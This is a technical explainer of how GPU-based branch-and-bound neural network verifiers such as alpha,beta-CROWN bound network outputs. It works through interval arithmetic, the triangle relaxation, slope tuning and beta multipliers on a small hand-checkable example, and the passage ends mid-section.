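# GPU-accelerated branch-and-bound verifiers for neural networks: how α,β-CROWN and similar tools work

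## What do these verifiers prove, and how does branch-and-bound help?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a claim about a trained network holds for every input in a chosen region, or to find an input that violates it. Testing cannot prove such a claim because it covers only the inputs tried. An image classifier may correctly label ten thousand slightly altered copies of a photograph and mislabel the next one. Before 2017, dedicated verifiers could handle only tiny networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) then proved several properties of a family of networks with 300 neurons each, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. One property was that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

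α,β-CROWN is the best known of the current tools. A team led by Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign develops it with contributors from several other universities and publishes the code under the name Verified Intelligence. CROWN is a 2018 method for carrying linear bounds through a network, α stands for adjustable slopes in those bounds, and β stands for multipliers that account for the splits made during a search. The tool took first place in this year's VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists several similar tools among the other entrants, including PyRAT, Bright and Vibecheck, which also run a branch-and-bound search and compute the bounds on a graphics processor (GPU).

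### The verification query

A verification query consists of a network, a region of allowed inputs and a property of the output. Suppose a classifier gives each image a score for "cat", "dog" and so on, and correctly labels a particular photograph as a cat. The region might contain every image that differs from the photograph by at most some small ε in each pixel value. This region is a box with one dimension per pixel value, or 3,072 dimensions for a 32×32 colour image. The property is that "cat" keeps the highest score everywhere in the box.

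Verifiers reduce this to the sign of f(x), the cat score minus the dog score. If f(x) is above 0 for every x in the box, no allowed change can switch the label from cat to dog, and a similar f covers each of the other labels. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) shows that the same method works for any linear condition on the outputs, which becomes one extra layer at the end of the network, and for any combination of such conditions with "and" and "or", which becomes a few more layers. The verifier then has to determine whether the minimum of f over the box is above 0. It doesn't need the exact minimum, because a lower bound above 0 proves the property and a single input with f(x) at or below 0 refutes it.

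Images are the most common case, but the same form can also express the stability of a system with a neural controller. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does this by building f from the controller, the equations of motion and an energy-like function that must fall at every step.

A verifier is sound if it never returns "verified" for a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns a definite yes or no. An incomplete verifier may be sound and still return "unknown" for true properties. Even a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Complete verifiers also return "unknown" when they reach a time limit, because completeness assumes unlimited time.

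### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has one input, x, between -1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

- a = x
- b = x - 0.5
- f = 0.6 - ReLU(a) + 2 ReLU(b)

ReLU, the most common activation function in this field, is max(0, z). It leaves a positive input unchanged (the neuron is active) and turns a negative one into 0 (the neuron is inactive). We want to prove that f stays above 0. With so few neurons, we can work out the exact answer in three lines.

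| Range of x | ReLU(a) | ReLU(b) | f | Smallest f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0 to 0.5 | x | 0 | 0.6 - x | 0.1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | x | x - 0.5 | x - 0.4 | 0.1 |

The true minimum is therefore 0.1, at x = 0.5, and the property holds. A verifier cannot build this table for a real network because it would have too many rows, so it starts with a method that needs less computation.

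Interval arithmetic takes the least computation of the available methods. It pushes ranges forward one layer at a time. Since a lies between -1 and 1, ReLU(a) lies between 0 and 1. Since b lies between -1.5 and 0.5, ReLU(b) lies between 0 and 0.5. The worst combination for f is the largest ReLU(a) with the smallest ReLU(b), which gives 0.6 - 1 + 0 = -0.4. This lower bound is valid but too low to prove the property, because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent. ReLU(a) reaches 1 only at x = 1, while ReLU(b) is 0 only when x is 0.5 or less, so no input produces both.

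### The triangle relaxation

A better bound must account for how the neurons depend on x, which is difficult because ReLU has a kink at 0. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u, its pre-activation bounds. If l is at least 0, the neuron is active for every allowed input and its output is z. If u is at most 0, the output is always 0. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the verifier can treat it as linear without loosening the bound. The difficulty comes from unstable neurons, for which l < 0 < u. Both neurons of the small network are unstable.

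For an unstable neuron with output y, Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaced the kinked curve with three linear inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l)

On a graph of y against z, these linear constraints enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), so this is called the "triangle" relaxation. The true curve runs along the triangle's two lower sides. No smaller convex shape contains the curve, so no set of linear constraints on one neuron by itself can be tighter. The triangle's area is u|l|/2, so tighter pre-activation bounds shrink it and reduce the error the relaxation can introduce.

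Once every unstable neuron has its triangle, all the constraints are linear, and finding the smallest f is a linear program (LP), which reliable solvers have handled for decades. In the small network, f falls as ReLU(a) grows, so the solver sets ReLU(a) to the slanted upper side of its triangle, (x + 1)/2. It sets ReLU(b) to the lower sides of its triangle, which match the true ReLU. The smallest value of 0.6 - (x + 1)/2 + 2 max(0, x - 0.5) is -0.15, again at x = 0.5. There the triangle allows ReLU(a) = 0.75, but the true value is 0.5. This difference of 0.25 is the entire gap between the LP's minimum of -0.15 and the true minimum of 0.1.

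The slanted side matters because replacing it with a flat ceiling, y ≤ u, as Reluplex did, gives -0.4 again on this network. But even the triangle leaves the query undecided. Solving the LP more precisely would not help, since -0.15 is its exact answer, so the verifier has to change the problem itself.

### The branch-and-bound loop

Branch-and-bound, an optimisation method from the 1960s, divides a hard problem into cases until each is easy enough for a crude bound to settle. For verification, the loop works as follows.

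1. Compute a lower bound on f for every open subproblem. At the start there is only one, the whole query.
2. Discard each subproblem whose bound is above 0, since it cannot contain a violation.
3. Split a remaining subproblem into two that together cover it.
4. Repeat until no subproblem remains, in which case the property holds, or until some input turns up with f at or below 0, in which case it fails.

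Verifiers most commonly split on an unstable neuron, requiring its input to be at least 0 in one subproblem and below 0 in the other. The neuron is linear in each subproblem, so the verifier no longer needs the triangle relaxation for it.

Splitting neuron a once is enough to verify the small network. In the half where a is at least 0, ReLU(a) equals x exactly, and the LP returns the true minimum of 0.1. In the half where a is negative, ReLU(a) is 0, so f is at least 0.6. Both bounds are above 0, so the loop discards both subproblems and the property is proved. Branch-and-bound is appealing largely because it has to split only as many neurons as the proof needs. Here, neuron b kept its triangle relaxation throughout.

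The loop is sound whenever the bounding step is sound and the subproblems cover the region. If it stops early, the smallest lower bound among the remaining subproblems is still a valid bound for the whole query. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) stopped their complete verifier early to use it as a strong incomplete one.

Bunel and colleagues found that Reluplex and Ehlers's tool, Planet, were both special cases of this loop, although both came out of work on logical satisfiability solvers. Verifiers differ in how they pick the next subproblem, split it and compute the bounds. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) describe most modern verifiers as combinations of case splitting with bound propagation, a substitute for the LP that requires less computation.

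### Why the search ends, and how long it can take

A ReLU network has finitely many neurons, and each split removes at least one from the list of unstable ones, so every branch of the search eventually reaches a subproblem with no unstable neurons. The network is a single linear function on that subproblem, and an LP gives the exact answer without any relaxation. Networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid never reach this point, because no finite number of splits makes those functions linear.

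Branch-and-bound can lose completeness when splits contradict each other and the bounding method ignores the split conditions. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) pointed this out after earlier work had taken completeness for granted. Suppose a search on the small network reaches the case where a is negative and b is at least 0. The first condition requires x < 0 and the second x ≥ 0.5, so no input satisfies both, and an LP solver will detect this. A faster bounding method might set ReLU(a) to 0 and ReLU(b) to b but drop the two conditions. It would then minimise 2x - 0.4 over the whole range from -1 to 1 and return -2.4. The search would be stuck on a subproblem that contains no inputs, with no neuron left to split. The paper proves that checking such subproblems with an LP solver restores completeness. The β multipliers later made it possible to detect these empty subproblems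 without an LP solver.

The search always ends, but it can take a very long time. With N unstable neurons there are up to 2^N combinations of phases, or about 2 × 10^90 for the 300 neurons of one collision-avoidance network. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every query. Actual searches usually stay far below the limit, partly because bounds prune whole branches early and partly because one split can also fix the phases of other neurons. In the small network, requiring b to be at least 0 forces x to be at least 0.5, which makes a active as well, whereas the opposite case leaves a undecided. *Learning to Split* (2025) gives a similar example in which one choice of first split fixes a second neuron and the other does not, so the order of splits can determine how large the tree becomes.

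### Splitting the input instead

A verifier can also split the input region into smaller boxes instead of splitting neurons. Every range in the network shrinks with the box, so some neurons become stable without being split. Contradictory cases never arise, because every box contains inputs. On the small network, even interval arithmetic succeeds this way. The verifier halves the range of x, then keeps halving any piece whose bound is still at or below 0. After five cuts, there are six intervals, all with bounds above 0. The last intervals verified are the short ones just above x = 0.5, where f is close to its minimum.

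The weakness of the approach is dimension. Halving a box once along each of its sides produces 32 pieces for the five inputs of a collision-avoidance network, and 2^3072 for a small colour image. Bunel and colleagues found input splitting very effective on small problems with few inputs and inadequate for large image networks, where they split neurons instead. Control problems tend to have few inputs, and there Li and colleagues rely on input splitting. (In the small network, splitting neuron a happens to be the same as cutting the input at 0, because a = x. In a larger network the boundary between a neuron's two phases generally runs at an angle through the box, and for neurons in later layers it bends.)

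### From linear programs to batches

Until about 2020, most branch-and-bound verifiers solved at least one linear program (LP) per subproblem. LP solvers are slow on large networks and hard to run in parallel on a GPU. GPUs work most efficiently when they apply the same matrix product to many inputs at once. Bound propagation consists almost entirely of such products, and every subproblem shares the same network weights, so a verifier can process hundreds or thousands of subproblems in one batch.

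The exchange can save time even when the search tree grows. On the easiest set of image queries that Xu and colleagues tried, an LP-based verifier needed an average of 585 branches and 522 seconds. Their GPU method, with the same basic rule for choosing neurons, averaged 2,589 branches and 12 seconds. It processed up to 400 subproblems per batch. Li and colleagues now say α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands at once.

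## How does one backward pass bound a whole network?

Bound propagation replaces the linear program with one linear function of the input that stays below f everywhere in the region. A short formula gives the minimum of a linear function over a box, so the verifier needs no solver. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) introduced CROWN, the version of this idea at the core of α,β-CROWN. CROWN starts at the output and works back to the input, replacing the ReLUs in each layer with straight lines.

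### Two lines for each unstable neuron

The triangle relaxation puts two lines below the ReLU curve and one above it. CROWN keeps a single line on each side, because a sum of straight lines is still a straight line, while the larger of two lines has a kink. For an unstable neuron whose input z lies between l and u, the lines are:

- upper line: u(z - l)/(u - l), the slanted side of the triangle
- lower line: αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1

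The lower line is valid for every such α because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. Slopes 0 and 1 give the two lower sides of the triangle, and slopes in between give lines through the corner where those sides meet.

The choice between the upper and the lower line depends on the sign of the neuron's coefficient. We want a lower bound on f. If f contains the neuron's output with a positive coefficient, f is smallest when that output is small, so CROWN uses the lower line. If the coefficient is negative, it uses the upper line. In the small network, f = 0.6 - ReLU(a) + 2 ReLU(b), so neuron a gets its upper line and neuron b its lower line:

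- -ReLU(a) ≥ -(a + 1)/2
- 2 ReLU(b) ≥ 2αb

Substituting a = x and b = x - 0.5 gives

f ≥ 0.6 - (x + 1)/2 + 2α(x - 0.5) = (2α - 0.5)x + 0.1 - α.

This is a straight line in x, so its minimum over the range from -1 to 1 is at one of the ends and equals 0.1 - α - |2α - 0.5|.

| α | Line below f | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 - 0.5x | -0.4, at x = 1 |
| 0.25 | -0.15 | -0.15, everywhere |
| 1 | 1.5x - 0.9 | -2.4, at x = -1 |

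The bound rises until α reaches 0.25 and then falls, so the best bound this method can give is -0.15. This equals the optimum of the triangle LP but still fails to prove the property. At α = 0.25, neuron a contributes -0.5x and neuron b contributes +0.5x, so the two terms cancel. Interval arithmetic misses this cancellation because it treats the neurons as independent.

### The same step in a deeper network

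Suppose CROWN has worked its way back to some hidden layer and has established that f ≥ w·ReLU(z) + c. Here z is the list of inputs to that layer's neurons, w holds one coefficient per neuron and c is a constant. Replacing every ReLU with the appropriate line gives

f ≥ wDz + c + d,

where D is a diagonal matrix with one entry per neuron and d is the sum of the constants that the lines contribute.

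| Neuron j | Diagonal entry of D | Contribution to d |
|---|---|---|
| Always active (l ≥ 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Always inactive (u ≤ 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Unstable, w ≥ 0 | α | 0 |
| Unstable, w < 0 | u/(u - l) | -w·u·l/(u - l) |

Each neuron has its own w, l, u and α. The contribution in the last row is always negative. For neuron a it is -0.5, which accounts for most of the 0.6 in the small network.

The inputs z are themselves linear in the outputs y of the layer before, z = Wy + b, where W is a weight matrix and b a list of constants (not the neuron b above). Substituting this loses nothing, and it turns wDz into (wDW)y + wDb. The bound again consists of coefficients times ReLU outputs plus a constant, so CROWN can repeat the step. The relevant sign is now that of the combined coefficient in wDW, which can differ from the sign of any single weight along the way. At the input, the bound has the form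 f(x) ≥ A·x + C, and for a network with L layers of weights

A = W⁽ᴸ⁾ D⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ W⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ … D⁽¹⁾ W⁽¹⁾.

The last step is to minimise A·x + C over the box. If every input can move by at most ε from a central point x₀, each one moves in whichever direction lowers the sum, and the minimum is

A·x₀ + C - ε(|A₁| + |A₂| + …).

With x₀ = 0 and ε = 1, this is the formula we found for the small network. Regions with other shapes need a different measure of the size of A. For example, if the region is a ball defined by Euclidean distance, the Euclidean length of A replaces the sum.

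The method also works for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, as long as two straight lines enclose the curve between l and u. Zhang and colleagues construct these lines from tangents and chords of the curve.

### Tuning the slopes

An earlier method, Fast-Lin, makes the lower line parallel to the upper one by setting α to u/(u - l). The original CROWN instead sets α to 1 if u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU curve. Zhang and colleagues measured the largest ε that each method could certify, averaged over 100 test images. CROWN's average was about 20% larger than Fast-Lin's on a four-layer network for handwritten digits and 26% larger on a seven-layer network for small colour photographs.

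On our small network, however, Fast-Lin gives a tighter bound than CROWN. Neuron b has u = 0.5 and |l| = 1.5, so CROWN's rule sets α = 0 and gives a bound of -0.4, no better than interval arithmetic. Fast-Lin's rule sets α = 0.25, the best slope here. Neither rule can always give the best slope, because each uses only the neuron's own bounds, and the best slope also depends on what the other neurons contribute to f.

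α-CROWN drops the fixed rule and optimises the slopes. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so a poor choice can only make the bound looser. Xu and colleagues tune all the slopes together by projected gradient ascent:

1. Compute the bound with the current slopes.
2. Compute how fast the bound changes with each α.
3. Move each α a small step in the direction that raises the bound. If this takes it outside the range from 0 to 1, reset it to the nearer end.
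4. Repeat, or stop and keep the best bound so far.

In the small network, the bound is α - 0.4 for slopes α up to 0.25 and 0.6 - 3α above that, so the best bound is -0.15, at α = 0.25. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.1, α moves to 0.1, 0.2 and then 0.3, and the bound goes from -0.4 to -0.3, -0.2 and back to -0.3. The last step overshot 0.25, and smaller steps would get closer to the best bound. All four values are valid lower bounds on f, so the verifier can stop at any of them.

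The best slope gives exactly the LP's answer because a minimum and a maximum can be swapped. At any x, the triangle LP places ReLU(b) on the higher of the triangle's two lower sides, which is the same as choosing the best α for that x. The LP takes the minimum over x of the maximum over α, whereas α-CROWN has to choose one α for all x, so it takes the maximum over α of the minimum over x. The two values are equal here because the expression is linear in x for fixed α and linear in α for fixed x, though in general the second can be smaller.

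*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) related the slopes in deeper networks to the variables of the LP's dual, a second optimisation problem with the same optimal value. The best slopes can therefore give the same bound as the LP if both methods use the same hidden-layer bounds. Gradient ascent may not find those slopes, and in practice it usually stops after a limited number of steps.

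### Where the hidden-layer bounds come from

The formulas for D and d need l and u for every neuron. In the first hidden layer, these follow directly from the input box. For a neuron in a later layer, CROWN treats the neuron's input as the network's output and runs the same backward pass from there, once for a lower bound and once for an upper bound. It does this layer by layer from the front, since each pass needs the bounds of all earlier layers.

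Suppose the small network had a second hidden layer, containing a neuron with input ReLU(a) - ReLU(b). The true range of this input is 0 to 0.5, so the neuron is always active. Interval arithmetic gives -0.5 to 1, and the backward pass with the best slopes gives -0.25 to 0.75. The neuron still counts as unstable with the tighter bounds, but the area of its triangle falls from 0.25 to about 0.09. The best slope for neuron b in the upper bound is 0.5, compared with 0.25 for f. A verifier can therefore get tighter results by keeping separate slopes for each quantity it bounds.

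These hidden-layer bounds take most of the computing time. Once they are available, bounding f takes about as long as one ordinary gradient computation, according to Li and colleagues. But every neuron beyond the first hidden layer needs passes of its own. For a network with m layers of n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues give a total time proportional to m²n³, because there are mn neurons and each pass takes time proportional to mn². Doubling the width of every layer therefore multiplies the time by eight. This is still modest compared with exact methods. Zhang and colleagues' implementation took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

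Because the hidden-layer bounds depend on the slopes in earlier layers, tuning can tighten them too, and this allows α-CROWN to beat an LP. An LP solver works with fixed triangles, since treating l and u as variables would make the problem nonlinear. When gradient ascent changes a slope in an early layer, the triangles in later layers can shrink, and the next step starts from a tighter relaxation. Xu and colleagues plotted this for one query. Before tuning, the bound was far below the optimum of an LP built on the initial hidden-layer bounds, and it overtook that optimum during 200 steps of tuning. They then built a new LP from the improved hidden-layer bounds, and its optimum was only slightly higher than the tuned bound. (The small network cannot show this effect, because its hidden-layer bounds are already exact.)

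### auto_LiRPA: bounds for any computation graph

The derivation so far assumes a plain stack of layers. For other designs, such as recurrent networks or Transformers, researchers at first had to derive the bounds by hand for each one. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, automated the derivation in an open-source library called auto_LiRPA. LiRPA stands for "linear relaxation based perturbation analysis", their general name for methods like CROWN. α,β-CROWN computes its bounds with this library.

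auto_LiRPA treats a model as a computation graph, in which each node is a simple operation such as an addition, a matrix product or a ReLU. Each type of operation needs one rule for turning a linear bound in terms of its output into a linear bound in terms of its inputs. For the product of two variables p and q with lower limits p₀ and q₀, for example, (p - p₀)(q - q₀) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives pq ≥ q₀p + p₀q - p₀q₀, and the right-hand side is linear. Li and colleagues list rules for several dozen operations, including division, sines and the softmax function.

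The library applies the rules backwards from the output. If several later operations use the same value, as happens when a connection skips a layer, the library adds their coefficients before moving further back. Xu, Shi and colleagues proved that the resulting bound is sound for any graph without loops. The procedure resembles backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, with linear bounds in place of derivatives. Since each step is differentiable, existing machine-learning software can compute the gradients for tuning α.

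The library also offers faster ways to bound the hidden layers. One method uses interval arithmetic for the hidden layers and runs the backward pass only for the output. The computation is then no longer multiplied by the number of hidden neurons, but the triangles are larger. Another method carries linear bounds forward from the input, which is fast when there are few inputs.

Linear bounds help some models more than others. Xu, Shi and colleagues tested two normally trained sentiment classifiers, allowing one word in each sentence to be replaced by a synonym. For a Transformer, interval arithmetic verified 0.6% of the test sentences, while a forward pass for the hidden layers followed by a backward pass for the output verified 65%. For an LSTM, an older recurrent design, the same combination of passes verified none.

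### Fast and Complete: the bounds inside the search

Before 2020, verifiers that split neurons mostly used bound propagation to compute hidden-layer bounds for an LP. Most researchers thought it too loose to replace the LP. *Fast and Complete*, in which Xu and colleagues introduced the tuned slopes, was the first to use bound propagation as the main bounding step of a branch-and-bound search on a GPU.

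1. Bound the whole query, using 100 gradient steps to tune the slopes.
2. Take a batch of open subproblems and choose one unstable neuron to split in each.
3. Impose each split by changing the neuron's pre-activation bounds: l becomes 0 in one half and u becomes 0 in the other.
4. Bound all the new subproblems together on the GPU with up to 10 gradient steps, stopping early if the bound rises above 0 or no longer improves.
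5. Discard the subproblems that this proves and return the rest to the pool.

Xu and colleagues say on a poster about the work that bound propagation is about 100 times faster per bound than an LP, before any tuning. They switched off parts of the design one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The comparison below again uses the easiest set of image queries.

| Bounding method | Average time | Speedup over LP |
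|---|---|---|
| LP | 522 s | 1 |
| Batches on the GPU, slopes not tuned | 587 s | 0.9 |
| Tuned slopes, one split at a time | 94 s | 5.6 |
| Tuned slopes and batches | 12 s | 44 |

The GPU batches alone brought no gain because the untuned bounds were too loose for the search to discard enough subproblems, but tuning the bounds made the batches worthwhile. On the hardest queries for the same network, the full method was only 4.5 times faster than the LP-based verifier. This figure understates the difference because runs ended after an hour, and the LP-based verifier reached that limit on 35% of these queries, compared with 13% for the new method.

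Step 3 is the weak point of the design. It makes the neuron linear but drops the split condition, so a search can get stuck on contradictory splits. Dropping the condition also loosens the bounds of ordinary subproblems, because the final minimisation still covers the whole input box. After a split, even the best slopes can give a looser bound than an LP with the same hidden-layer bounds.

Xu and colleagues therefore used an LP solver as a fallback. When the pool reached 12,000 open subproblems, the program solved them as LPs, using the hidden-layer bounds from α-CROWN. If the LP solver proved a subproblem or found it empty, the program next tried its parent, the subproblem it was split from. Settling the parent also settles every subproblem below it in the search tree, so a few slow LP calls could eliminate many subproblems.

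### The convex relaxation barrier

Without splits, there is a limit to how much gradient ascent can tighten the bounds, which Salman and colleagues called the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to every method that replaces each activation function separately with a convex shape around its curve. For ReLU the smallest such shape is the triangle, so the limit is the optimum of the triangle LP when the hidden-layer bounds also come from triangle LPs. Some methods work with a dual of the original, exact problem instead of a relaxation, but the paper proves that they reach the same value. α-CROWN can beat an LP that uses quickly computed hidden-layer bounds, as in the experiment described above, but it cannot beat one whose hidden-layer bounds come from triangle LPs.

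Computing the limit takes a lot of computer time because it requires two LPs for every hidden neuron. Salman and colleagues did so for a range of image classifiers, using more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. One of the classifiers was a small digit network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause mistakes). Each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A fast method of the CROWN type verified 28.7% of the test images, the full set of LPs verified 38.4%, and an exact solver, with an hour per image, verified 65.6%. At least 27% of the images were therefore safe, but no method subject to this limit could verify them. A gradient-based attack found violations for 16%.

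The gap depends heavily on how the network was trained. For a network of the same size trained to do well under this kind of relaxation, the LPs verified 83% of the images and the exact solver verified 86%. The barrier may therefore matter little to a developer who can choose the training method, but it often matters to someone who has to verify an existing network.

Several methods overcome this limit. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one neuron at a time, but it relates the neuron's output to each of its input values, while the triangle uses only their weighted sum. The resulting relaxation is tighter, and a fast propagation method based on it outperformed the best possible triangle-based method. Other methods add constraints that link several neurons. Salman and colleagues also suggested combining relaxations with branch-and-bound, where each split removes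 one triangle.

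## How are splits enforced without a linear-programming solver?

Each split replaces one neuron's triangle with an exact line and adds a split constraint such as "b is at least 0". An LP solver takes the constraint as one more inequality. CROWN has no way to include it, so *Fast and Complete* kept the exact line and dropped the constraint. β-CROWN, which Wang and colleagues published the following year, restores the constraint as an extra term in the backward pass, weighted by an adjustable multiplier β.

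### A split that makes the bound worse

Splitting neuron a first, as we did with the LP, would hide the problem, because plain bound propagation then proves both halves without using the split constraints. If a is at least 0, setting b's slope to 0.5 gives a bound of 0.1. If a is negative, a slope of 0 gives 0.6.

Suppose the search splits b instead and keeps a's bounds at -1 and 1. Before this split, the best bound was -0.15. In the branch where b is at least 0, ReLU(b) equals b, so

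f ≥ 0.6 - (x + 1)/2 + 2(x - 0.5) = 1.5x - 0.9.

The minimum over the range from -1 to 1 is -2.4, at x = -1. But b is -1.5 at that input, so the input doesn't belong to this branch. In the branch where b is negative, ReLU(b) is 0 and the line is 0.1 - 0.5x. Its minimum is -0.4, at x = 1, but b is 0.5 there, so that input doesn't belong to its branch either.

Both bounds are worse than the one we had before splitting. The old lower line for neuron b was 0.25b. In the first branch, the new line is b, which is higher than 0.25b when b is positive but lower when b is negative, and the final minimisation still covers the inputs where b is negative. The verifier could reuse the parent's bound of -0.15, since a bound for a region holds for every part of it, but then the split would not have improved the bound.

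A neuron split usually leaves a region that isn't a box, so the simple formula for the minimum of a linear function over a box doesn't apply. When Li and colleagues split the input instead, the formula still applies, because they minimise over a smaller box.

### Adding a multiplier

β-CROWN keeps the whole box and changes the function. In the branch where b is at least 0, it adds -βb to the lower bound, for some β that is at least 0. For every input in the branch this term is 0 or negative, so a valid lower bound stays valid:

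f ≥ 1.5x - 0.9 - β(x - 0.5) = (1.5 - β)x - 0.9 + 0.5β.

For inputs outside the branch, b is negative and the term is positive. It therefore lifts the line exactly where the misleading minimum was.

| β | Line | Minimum from -1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5x - 0.9 | -2.4, at x = -1 |
| 0.5 | x - 0.65 | -1.65, at x = -1 |
| 1 | 0.5x - 0.4 | -0.9, at x = -1 |
| 1.5 | -0.15 | -0.15, everywhere |
| 2 | 0.1 - 0.5x | -0.4, at x = 1 |

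All five lines pass through -0.15 at x = 0.5, because b, and therefore the extra term, is 0 there. Raising β rotates the line around that point. The line is flat at β = 1.5. Beyond that, it slopes the other way and the bound starts to fall.

In the branch where b is negative, the extra term is +βb, and the line becomes (β - 0.5)x + 0.1 - 0.5β. The bound rises from -0.4 at β = 0 to -0.15 at β = 0.5. (The term treats the condition b < 0 as b ≤ 0. This only adds the boundary between the two branches, so it's harmless.)

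Neither branch is proved yet. The lowest value of f is 0.1 on both sides of the split, and the missing 0.25 is the error in neuron a's triangle from the first LP. Splitting b does not reduce that error as long as a keeps its old bounds. The verifier has to split a as well, or do extra computation to tighten a's bounds inside each branch.

### The same term at every layer

In a deeper network, the backward pass reaches a hidden layer with f ≥ w·ReLU(z) + c and replaces the ReLUs with lines to get f ≥ wDz + c + d. β-CROWN treats each split neuron as always active or always inactive, so its entry in D is 1 or 0. It also adds a second diagonal matrix, S, to the layer to record the direction of each split.

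| Neuron j | Diagonal entry of S | Term added to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Split, with zⱼ ≥ 0 | -1 | -βⱼzⱼ |
| Split, with zⱼ < 0 | +1 | +βⱼzⱼ |
| Not split | 0 | none |

With one multiplier per neuron in the list β, the sum of these terms is βᵀSz, and the bound becomes

f ≥ (wD + βᵀS)z + c + d.

Wang and colleagues derive this with Lagrange multipliers, a standard way of moving a constraint into the function being minimised. Leaving out the constants, they start from an exact identity:

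minimum of wDz over the inputs that satisfy the splits = min over x of max over β ≥ 0 of (wD + βᵀS)z,

where x on the right ranges over the whole box. If x satisfies every split, the largest value comes from β = 0, or from any β whose extra terms are all 0, and it is just wDz. If x violates a split, the multiplier for that split can grow forever and the inner maximum is infinite, so x cannot be the minimiser. The two sides are therefore equal, but the right-hand side is no easier to compute, since it calls for a separate best β at every x.

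The next step exchanges the maximum and the minimum:

min over x of max over β ≥ 0 ≥ max over β ≥ 0 of min over x.

This inequality is called weak duality. It holds because, for any fixed β, the extra terms are at most 0 at the input where the constrained minimum lies. The value with those terms added is therefore no higher than the constrained minimum at that input, and the minimum over the whole box is no higher than that value. The new order suits bound propagation because the verifier can fix one β for all inputs, carry the linear function back to the box and apply the usual formula.

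The pass then substitutes z = Wy + b as before, which turns the coefficients into (wD + βᵀS)W, and the preceding layer adds its own S and multipliers. A multiplier in a late layer can therefore change how the pass bounds earlier neurons. Suppose the small network had a second-layer neuron with input h = ReLU(a) - ReLU(b) + 0.1, and a split required h ≥ 0. The added term -βh lowers the coefficient of ReLU(a) by β and raises that of ReLU(b) by β. If the coefficient of ReLU(a) was 1, setting β = 2 makes it -1, so the pass has to use a's upper line instead of its lower one.

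At the input, the result has the form

f(x) ≥ (A + Pβ)·x + q·β + C,

where β now lists the multipliers from all layers. A and C are what CROWN would produce without multipliers, while P and q collect the effect of each multiplier on the coefficients and on the constant. In the first branch of the example, A = 1.5, C = -0.9, P = -1 and q = 0.5. For a box with centre x₀ in which each input can move by up to ε, the lower bound is

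g(β) = (A + Pβ)·x₀ + q·β + C - ε‖A + Pβ‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The final problem is to maximise g over all β with no negative entries.

With the slopes α and the hidden-layer bounds held fixed, g is concave, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. In the example, g rises with slope 1.5 until β = 1.5, then falls with slope 0.5. When a multiplier flips the sign of an earlier coefficient, P and q change, but g stays concave because the pass always takes whichever line gives the lower value. In practice, the verifier tunes α at the same time as β, so the coefficients contain products of slopes and multipliers, and the joint problem need not be concave.

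### Why the optimisation does not have to finish

Every row of the table above gives a correct lower bound for its branch, including the row for β = 2, which overshoots. The same is true in any network, because the soundness argument depends only on the sign of each multiplier, not on whether it is optimal. The verifier can therefore stop the gradient ascent after any step. Each β must stay at or above 0, because a negative β would add a positive amount for inputs inside the branch. Projected gradient ascent resets negative values to 0, just as it keeps each α between 0 and 1.

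If an LP solver that works directly on x and z stops early at a point in the relaxed region, the value of f there may be above the minimum, so it proves nothing about the rest of the region. Multipliers give a bound that is never above the minimum, so the bound is valid even if the search for better multipliers stops early. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) calls a list of non-negative multipliers that establishes a bound a dual bound certificate. Checking a certificate takes a single calculation, regardless of how the verifier found the multipliers. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) classes α,β-CROWN as a search that produces such a certificate at each node.

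The extra term also adds little computation. S is diagonal, so applying it takes one multiplication per neuron, and the compute-heavy products with W are the same as before. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) calls this encoding the key innovation of β-CROWN, since subproblems no longer need an LP.

### How close the result comes to the LP

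Weak duality leaves open how much the exchange of maximum and minimum costs. With the best α and β, it costs nothing compared with the LP. Wang and colleagues compare their bound with an LP that contains the following constraints:

- the input box and the linear equations between layers
- a triangle for every unstable neuron that the search has not split
- the exact line and the sign condition for every split neuron

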